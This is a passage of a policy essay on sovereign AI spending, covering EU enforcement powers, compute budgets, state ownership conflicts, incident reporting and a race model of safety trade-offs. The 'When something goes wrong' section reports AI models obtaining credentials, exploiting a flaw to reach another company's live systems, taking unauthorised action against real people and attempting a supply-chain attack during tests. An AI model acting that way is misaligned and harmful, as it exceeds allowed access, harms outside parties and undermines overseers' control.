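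A country could try to bargain directly with Washington, offering safety and security commitments in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. Stanford's workshop participants thought this would work best for countries with something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. They also warned that such leverage may work only once, since American companies would find other suppliers after the first threat.

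### The power to exclude

The European Union relies on its market to oversee advanced AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, require access to a model or its source code, and test the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It can order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from sale, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers must also notify the Commission when a model passes 10^25 calculations in training, and report serious incidents involving their most capable models.

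An American company has to comply with EU rules if it wants European customers, and the Commission would have the same powers if Europe had no AI data centres. Britain has more testing experience than the Commission but none of its powers. South Korea's own law, in force since January 2026, caps fines at 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible sum for a frontier developer.

Market power also has limits, because a company can keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its Llama models. The AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market, while some of the most capable systems are still inside the laboratories. The Commission also needs people who can judge what it finds when it uses its powers. Its AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on research funding or on getting businesses to use AI.

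National clusters do little to help a state monitor large training runs. SK Telecom's planned run for A.X K1 was a quarter of the size at which Europe requires notification. South Korea set its threshold for safety duties at 10^26 calculations, forty times the size of the planned run. Many foreign models would also fall below that threshold, including most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.

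A host country would learn more if foreign companies trained frontier models within its borders. The planned Abu Dhabi campus, where G42 is building capacity for OpenAI, could in theory put the Emirati government in that position. The government could see how much power the site draws and who rents it, but it would need the tenant's cooperation to know what the chips were computing. It would also have to be willing to impose conditions on a tenant it had worked hard to attract.

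### When something goes wrong

AI agents have already caused incidents that crossed company boundaries. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The models were running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI believed was an isolated test environment. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment, and reject the popular description of models "going rogue". They argue that any organisation can practise containment on its own machines without owning a frontier model.

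A good argument for domestic compute is that public teams learn how to contain capable open models by running them. Even specialists need practice at this. AISI disclosed in 2026 that during one of its routine cyber tests, agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they trust. The institute has since tightened the security of its test environment and says more work remains.

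A state can respond to an incident at a foreign company only if it finds out about it. In October 2026 the Trump administration's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. The same month, the British government announced plans for new incident response and changes to the law, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). A reporting duty costs far less than a data centre, and it also covers companies that will never rent space in one.

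Sovereign AI spending should help states most in overseeing the AI they use themselves. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the logs, repeat a disputed decision and replace the model if it performs badly. A ministry that rents a chatbot has to negotiate for all of this. Britain is also paying for new tools, for example through a £100 million competition for start-ups that could cut hospital waiting lists or strengthen national security (UK government, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*).

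Oversight still requires knowing which systems are in use. The Public Accounts Committee examined AI in government in March 2025 and found that departments had published only 33 records in the official register of algorithmic tools. Finishing the register would take civil servants some months but would not require GPUs.

### Budgets for testing and for machines

In October 2026 the British chancellor, John Healey, announced more than £700 million in total for AI safety and British technology firms (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). The government itemised £621 million of this, two-thirds of it for security, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) lists £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for AISI, the institute that tests models, and an extra £60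 million for the Sovereign AI fund. The remaining security money goes to two cyber-defence programmes. So "AI safety" here mostly means protecting the country from attackers, and less than a fifth of the itemised money goes to AISI.

Britain still funds AI safety generously relative to the other countries here. The table compares each country's AI safety funding with a compute funding figure from its own budget documents.

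| Country | Safety and evaluation | Compute | Safety money per 100 spent on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2026 | £120 million for AISI | £400 million for new chips in the national AI supercomputer | 30 |
| Canada, 2024 budget | C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute | Up to C$2 billion over five years | 2.5 |
| India, 2024 AI mission | ₹205 million over five years for "safe and trusted AI" | ₹45.6 billion over five years | 0.4 |

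The British chip money comes from *A decisive shift to power British AI*, a separate UK government hardware plan that also includes £120 million for developing AI hardware, the same amount AISI received in October. The British sums may cover different periods, so the figure of 30 is only a rough guide. Safety institutes can also use public compute that is counted in the other column.

Testing is much cheaper than building, so a low ratio does not prove neglect. The absolute sums are more informative. AISI's £120 million would pay for 200 specialists for four years, assuming each costs £150,000 a year including overheads. India's ₹205 million comes to less than half a million dollars a year, enough for a handful of engineers, while the country's AI mission offers 38,000 GPUs. The mission could greatly improve its oversight by moving 1 percent of its compute budget to safety, which would roughly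 triple the safety funding.

The EU's budget also favors AI infrastructure over oversight. In 2025 the Commission advertised a contract worth about €9 million for outside help in testing general-purpose models for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The EU is ready to spend up to €5 billion on gigafactories, more than 500 times the value of that contract, though the contract is only part of what the AI Office spends on oversight.

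### The state as owner and referee

Spending on national AI also gives governments a stake in the companies they may need to restrain. In Britain, the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in AI companies, is in the same department as AISI, which tests AI. In *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, Reeves, then chancellor, said the unit had bought shares in three companies and supported six with compute. According to IT Pro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*, the unit also offers start-ups help to "navigate and shape regulatory innovation" and would take some of its staff from AISI. The unit's chair, James Wise, was to remain a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton.

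The conflict of interest is mild so far, because AISI has no power to punish anyone and the fund's companies are small. It would become serious if Parliament gave the institute powers over developers while its colleagues at the fund held shares in some of them. South Korea is closer to this, because the science ministry that chooses and funds the national model teams also administers the country's AI law. The Commission's AI Office both promotes European AI and enforces the AI Act. In Abu Dhabi, the national security adviser chairs G42.

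Companies also pay for some of the state's safety work. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are to give up to £200 million in resources to Britain's new biosecurity lab, about twice what the government budgeted for it. The companies know a great deal about how people might misuse their models, so their help may improve the lab, but it will also make it harder for the lab to criticise them.

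Other industries give reasons to worry about states overseeing what they promote or own. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, after years of complaints that it put promotion first. When the Fukushima disaster happened in 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted the industry. The government replaced the agency with an independent regulator the following year. In a 2016 study, the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found that publicly owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States broke environmental and drinking-water rules more often than private ones and were less likely to face penalties.

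Defenders of public ownership reply that it gives a government information and control that no regulator has. A shareholder with a seat on the board can hear about a dangerous result before the public does, and a majority owner can replace the managers or stop a project without going to court. This argument is fair for a wholly owned company such as Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, but much weaker for small stakes in start-ups, which give the state little control. An owner who learns of a problem may also lose money by revealing it, so the ministry that made the investment may keep the information to itself.

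Governments can limit the damage by housing the testing body and the fund in different departments, and by publishing test results for state-backed companies on the same terms as for other companies. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has long advised its members to separate the state's role as owner from its role as regulator.

### From domestic models to foreign ones

The systems that worry governments most come from companies in which they own no stake. Testing domestic models only partly prepares a state to oversee these systems. Engineers can reuse their methods on any model they can access, and AISI has published its testing toolkit, Inspect, which safety institutes in several countries now use. But legal authority over a Korean developer gives the Korean government no authority over OpenAI. An institute that tested only national models would first see a dangerous ability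 a year or more after the leading developers' customers had it.

AISI's work on foreign models gives more warning. Open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber abilities by several months, so a state that has tested a new closed model has perhaps half a year to prepare before anyone can download something similar. The gap has shrunk from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025, but AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the latest jumps in ability.

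Governments without such a testing body can share in the results of those that have one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries, and AISI agreed in 2026 to work with Germany and Australia on advanced AI. A partnership costs much less than a cluster, and a government learns more about the frontier from it. But partners are also limited by AISI's access to models. While Washington was keeping the newest American models from British testers, the testers could not have told Germany or Australia anything about those models before release.

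## Does the spending speed up the AI race?

Testing gives a government a few months' warning before a dangerous ability spreads. That government may shorten the warning if its AI budget helps the leading developers build their next model sooner. It could do this by buying chips, hosting foreign developers in its data centres, buying shares in those developers, funding new competitors or loosening rules.

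### Chip sales

Sovereign AI brought Nvidia about $30 billion in its last full financial year, or 14 percent of its revenue. Nvidia has grown quickly since then, reporting revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 2026. If governments are still spending $30 billion a year, they now account for about 6 percent of its sales. If their purchases have grown as fast as its revenue, they are spending about $65 billion a year. In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that customers other than the largest cloud companies would make up roughly half of its data-centre business, Fortune (2026) reported. That is a very loose upper limit on governments' share, because the group also includes regional cloud firms and ordinary businesses.

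These sales probably do little to speed up chip design. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the latest quarter, three times its operating expenses, so it is not short of money for research. Government orders could matter more if they persuade Nvidia's suppliers to build factories that would later serve the leading AI developers too. But companies and governments together will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres this year, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note, so suppliers would have plenty of reason to expand without these orders.

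### Stargate UAE

Hosting a frontier developer is a much more direct form of help. The five-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi was the largest such project outside the United States when the UAE and US presidents unveiled it in May 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion. G42 is building it for OpenAI and other American partners.

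In December 2026 a G42 company finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts and began preparing them for use (Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). At the 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per GPU that Woodward and Rogoyski assume, 200 megawatts could run roughly 110,000 to 150,000 GPUs. That is about the size of a large European gigafactory and around 30 times that of Abu Dhabi's government cloud. The full gigawatt could run 560,000 to 770,000 GPUs.

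Some of this capacity will serve the Emirates. Larry Ellison of Oracle says the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, also hopes to sell AI services abroad, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Even if OpenAI used the site only for inference, it could move that work out of its American data centres and free their chips for training.

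Emirati money also goes directly to the United States. The UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres and cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

The Gulf is attractive mainly because developers can build there quickly. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank the United States and the UAE as the two most competitive places for a data centre, largely because big projects move fastest there. If war delayed Emirati projects by a year and a half, the UAE would fall to fourth. Such a delay is a real possibility, because Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. Officials are now considering spreading the rest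 of the campus across the country, adding air defences and putting some of it underground, although G42 says work is going as planned.

OpenAI's programme for other countries could repeat the Emirati arrangement on a smaller scale. But OpenAI has already shelved the British project, so a signed partnership is weak evidence of how much computing capacity the company will get.

### Shares in the developers

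Sovereign wealth funds have also invested in frontier AI companies. Abu Dhabi's MGX holds shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the Qatari and Singaporean funds have invested in Anthropic. In November 2026, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing whether to join a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

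If the funds provided half of such a round, their $10 billion to $15 billion would cover three to five months of computing at Anthropic's current rate of about $40 billion a year. Private investors might have supplied the same money, so the true effect is smaller, but it is still more than most countries spend on their own AI. CNAS's index covers domestic projects, so it would leave out this money, which is some of the public funding most likely to speed up frontier AI development.

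### New competitors and local projects

National models have put almost no pressure on the leading developers, because most of these models are far behind. A company does not release a model early just because a Korean rival may catch up with last year's version. This could change if a state-backed team did as well as China's DeepSeek.

Many projects in CNAS's index serve only local users. Cape Town's GPU servers, Spain's 1HealthAI and France's Adastra2 are for researchers and local companies, and Abu Dhabi's government cloud mostly serves Emirati ministries and regulated industries. These projects buy American chips, but no frontier developer trains models on their systems.

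### The security dilemma

Spending can also speed up a race by frightening other states, even if no frontier developer receives the money. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950. A state arms itself because it feels unsafe, its neighbours cannot be sure of its intentions and arm in response, and they all end up spending more and being less safe. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and when offensive weapons are hard to tell from defensive ones.

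AI fits both conditions fairly well. The same cluster can serve hospitals or train a model for cyberattacks, and an outsider cannot easily tell which it is doing. Rendall and colleagues add that governments cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Two rivals could therefore each believe they were stronger, or each fear the other was about to pull ahead. If Abu Dhabi does disperse its data centres and bury some of them, other states will find them harder to count.

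The dilemma mostly concerns the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between them could lead to a rival's victory, a war, or the loss of human control over the AI. Some analysts they cite are less worried, because spies may quickly erase any lead or because a weaker state can protect its nuclear forces with countermeasures. Neither government has reason to fear a Swiss translation model or a cluster of 4,000 GPUs, but Beijing can reasonably see a five-gigawatt campus that excludes Chinese technology as an addition to American power.

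### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race could make AI less safe. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions.

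The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds risk in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives

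s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A high μ raises it, because ability then matters more than cutting corners.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader always wins, and only its margin over the runner-up matters. Call the margin Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. It has no reason to do so if the gain from winning at that level, s − Δ, is no more than the value of letting the leader win, s × (1 − e). The leader can therefore take precautions up to

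s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1.

The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's abilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a close rival has to hurry. Halving the enmity between two fully informed teams cuts the risk from 42 to 23 percent. Adding teams increases the danger except when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, more teams make it more likely that a strong and therefore careful team will win.

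### Why a distant follower may not count

Whether another national programme raises the risk depends on how capable it is. The model draws every team's capability from the same range, but national programmes do not come from the same range as OpenAI or Anthropic. Suppose the leader has a capability of 2.0 and the runner-up has 1.4. With full information and maximum enmity, the leader's safety level equals the margin between them, 0.6. A national programme with a capability of 0.2 would leave that level unchanged, while one at 1.7 would cut it to 0.3.

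By the same logic, a government that helps a developer already near the front matters more than one that builds its own weak AI model. The race model predicts that the leader will take fewer precautions if Emirati compute goes to the runner-up and narrows the lead, and that the result will be safer if the compute goes to the leader and widens it. It is hard to know whether OpenAI is the leader or the runner-up, especially when the best models are unreleased.

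The model has one race and one prize, and it leaves out laws, shared safety research and second chances after a small accident. Its results also depend on teams knowing how far along the others are. If a government exaggerates its national programme, a rival may believe it and count a team that isn't in the race. A team far behind the leader can also cause an accident with an older AI system. Armstrong and colleagues did not intend the percentages as forecasts.

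### Does the race lead governments to drop their rules?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments are giving up safety rules because they believe a faster AI industry will keep them secure. He rejects the three assumptions behind this. He writes that leads do not last, citing the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He also argues that good rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. He says that when states weaken their rules to get ahead of one another, they all become more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems nobody can control.

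Abiri's point about leads is the strongest. The claim that rules help innovation is less certain because, as he notes, much of the research concerns environmental regulation. A carmaker has years to redesign an engine, while an AI developer may release several models before a regulator finishes writing its guidance.

The European Union partly fits his argument. The companies behind the €150 billion investment pledge asked for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. Negotiators for the member states and the Parliament agreed on a delay the following May. The Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed were not ready, so the pledge may not have been decisive. The EU also kept its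 rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission can now enforce them. Overall, it relaxed the rules on how businesses use AI much more than the rules on the most advanced models.

US policy fit the argument better at first. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January 2025, and at the Paris summit that February Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China. But the ban never became law, and California passed its own law on frontier developers that September. Fear of China had encouraged the administration to remove rules, but by June 2026 it had also given the administration a reason to impose a much more abrupt one, using export controls to shut down a new model.

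South Korea, by contrast, tightened regulation on paper while it was paying teams to build national models. Its new AI law imposes safety duties on the largest models, but the fines are negligible. Sovereign AI spending does not automatically lead to looser rules, but a government that wants private investors to provide most of the money has more reason to listen when they ask for deregulation.

### How national programmes could slow the race

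The spending could also slow the leading developers by taking chips they would otherwise buy. If Nvidia can make only a fixed number of chips and governments take 6 to 14 percent of them, the leading developers would have 6 to 14 percent less compute, assuming they would otherwise have received their usual share of those chips. In Tadepalli's formula, progress in methods depends on research compute raised to the power 0.45, so the developers would advance about 3 to 7 percent more slowly, a delay of eleven days to three and a half weeks for each year of progress.

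Even this small effect may be overstated. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, so chip supply is not fixed, and larger orders encourage more production. A chip that a government buys and then rents to OpenAI also doesn't slow OpenAI down. If electricity limits AI development more than chips do, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's findings suggest, a country that offers a site with power ready speeds up the frontier.

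Defenders of sovereign AI also argue that a government that depends on American models may keep quiet about their dangers for fear of losing access, while one with its own computers and models can speak more freely. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance describes domestic capacity as a possible deterrent against a cut-off. Such a deterrent might protect a government that wants to press for limits on AI, although nobody has shown that any government has used its capacity this way.

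The best-known European case suggests that having domestic AI companies can make governments less willing to regulate. In November 2023, during the final negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral to protect, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. The EU adopted binding rules anyway. Domestic capacity made these governments less dependent on American companies, but their local companies wanted looser rules.

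### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Later that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only when they can show adequate safeguards.

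A waiting period shrinks the leaders' lead. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and keep working through a 90-day wait, the gap falls to four months. Most national programmes are a year or more behind, so they could not overtake the leaders in that time. Washington therefore has little reason to refuse a pause because of South Korea or Switzerland, although it may well refuse one because of China.

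Middle powers have said much less in public about pacing, and their budgets suggest they intend to keep building. EuroHPC opened its gigafactory tender two days after the employees' letter, and South Korea plans to nearly double its public spending on computing in 2027. Britain's technology secretary has rejected a pause in AI development, though Amodei, whose proposal is much narrower, also opposes a general pause. Britain has done more than most to make pacing workable, since governments need testers who can recognise risky training before they can block it.

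One explanation for this reticence, from Stanford's workshop a month before the letter, is that many governments worry more about development and about AI displacing informal workers than about catastrophic risks. Participants thought these priorities could change if powerful models spread and caused serious harm across borders, for example by disabling critical infrastructure. These governments would then see pacing more as protection than as a rich country's attempt to keep its lead.

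### A test for individual projects

A project's effect on the race depends on who uses the compute, who earns the money, what conditions the parties attach, and whether someone would have built it anyway. Stargate UAE, A.X K1 and Adastra2 differ greatly on these points.

| Question | Stargate UAE | A.X K1 (South Korea) | Adastra2 (France) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the compute? | OpenAI and other American partners, and some Emirati customers | SK Telecom, to train a national model | Researchers who apply through a national scheme |
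| Who earns the money? | G42, Oracle, Nvidia and the developers who sell services from it | Nvidia, and SK Telecom if the model sells | AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, from a €25 million budget |
| What are the conditions? | The UAE cuts AI ties with China and invests in American data centres | Train from scratch and pass the government's evaluations | Users must win an allocation of time |
| Would it exist anyway? | Probably, but later or somewhere else | In part | Probably not |

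Adastra2 has no plausible effect on the race. It draws about 37 kilowatts, while the first buildings in Abu Dhabi can draw more than 5,000 times as much. French taxpayers paid for a machine that a private company would have had little reason to offer researchers, and no frontier developer benefits from it.

A.X K1 is almost as harmless. SK Telecom bought its own GPUs and had built language models before, so it would probably have made something similar without the grants, perhaps by adapting a foreign model again. The government's conditions gave South Korea a more experienced team. If that team ever reached the frontier, the spending would have sped up the race by adding a serious competitor.

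Stargate UAE is the project that clearly speeds up frontier development. Its effect can be roughly estimated by multiplying its capacity by the share that frontier developers use and by the share that nobody would have built elsewhere in the same period. For example, if frontier developers used 80 percent of the first 200 megawatts, and half of that would not have existed without Emirati backing, the UAE would have added 80 megawatts to frontier development. Both percentages are invented, but an Emirati official with access to the contracts could replace them with real ones.

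The known conditions apply to the UAE, not to its tenant, OpenAI. In return, the UAE could have asked OpenAI for commitments that would also help other countries, such as reporting serious incidents at the site or telling the Emirati government before starting a very large training run there. Abu Dhabi's bargaining position is strongest before the later phases are built, because developers value how quickly it can supply power.
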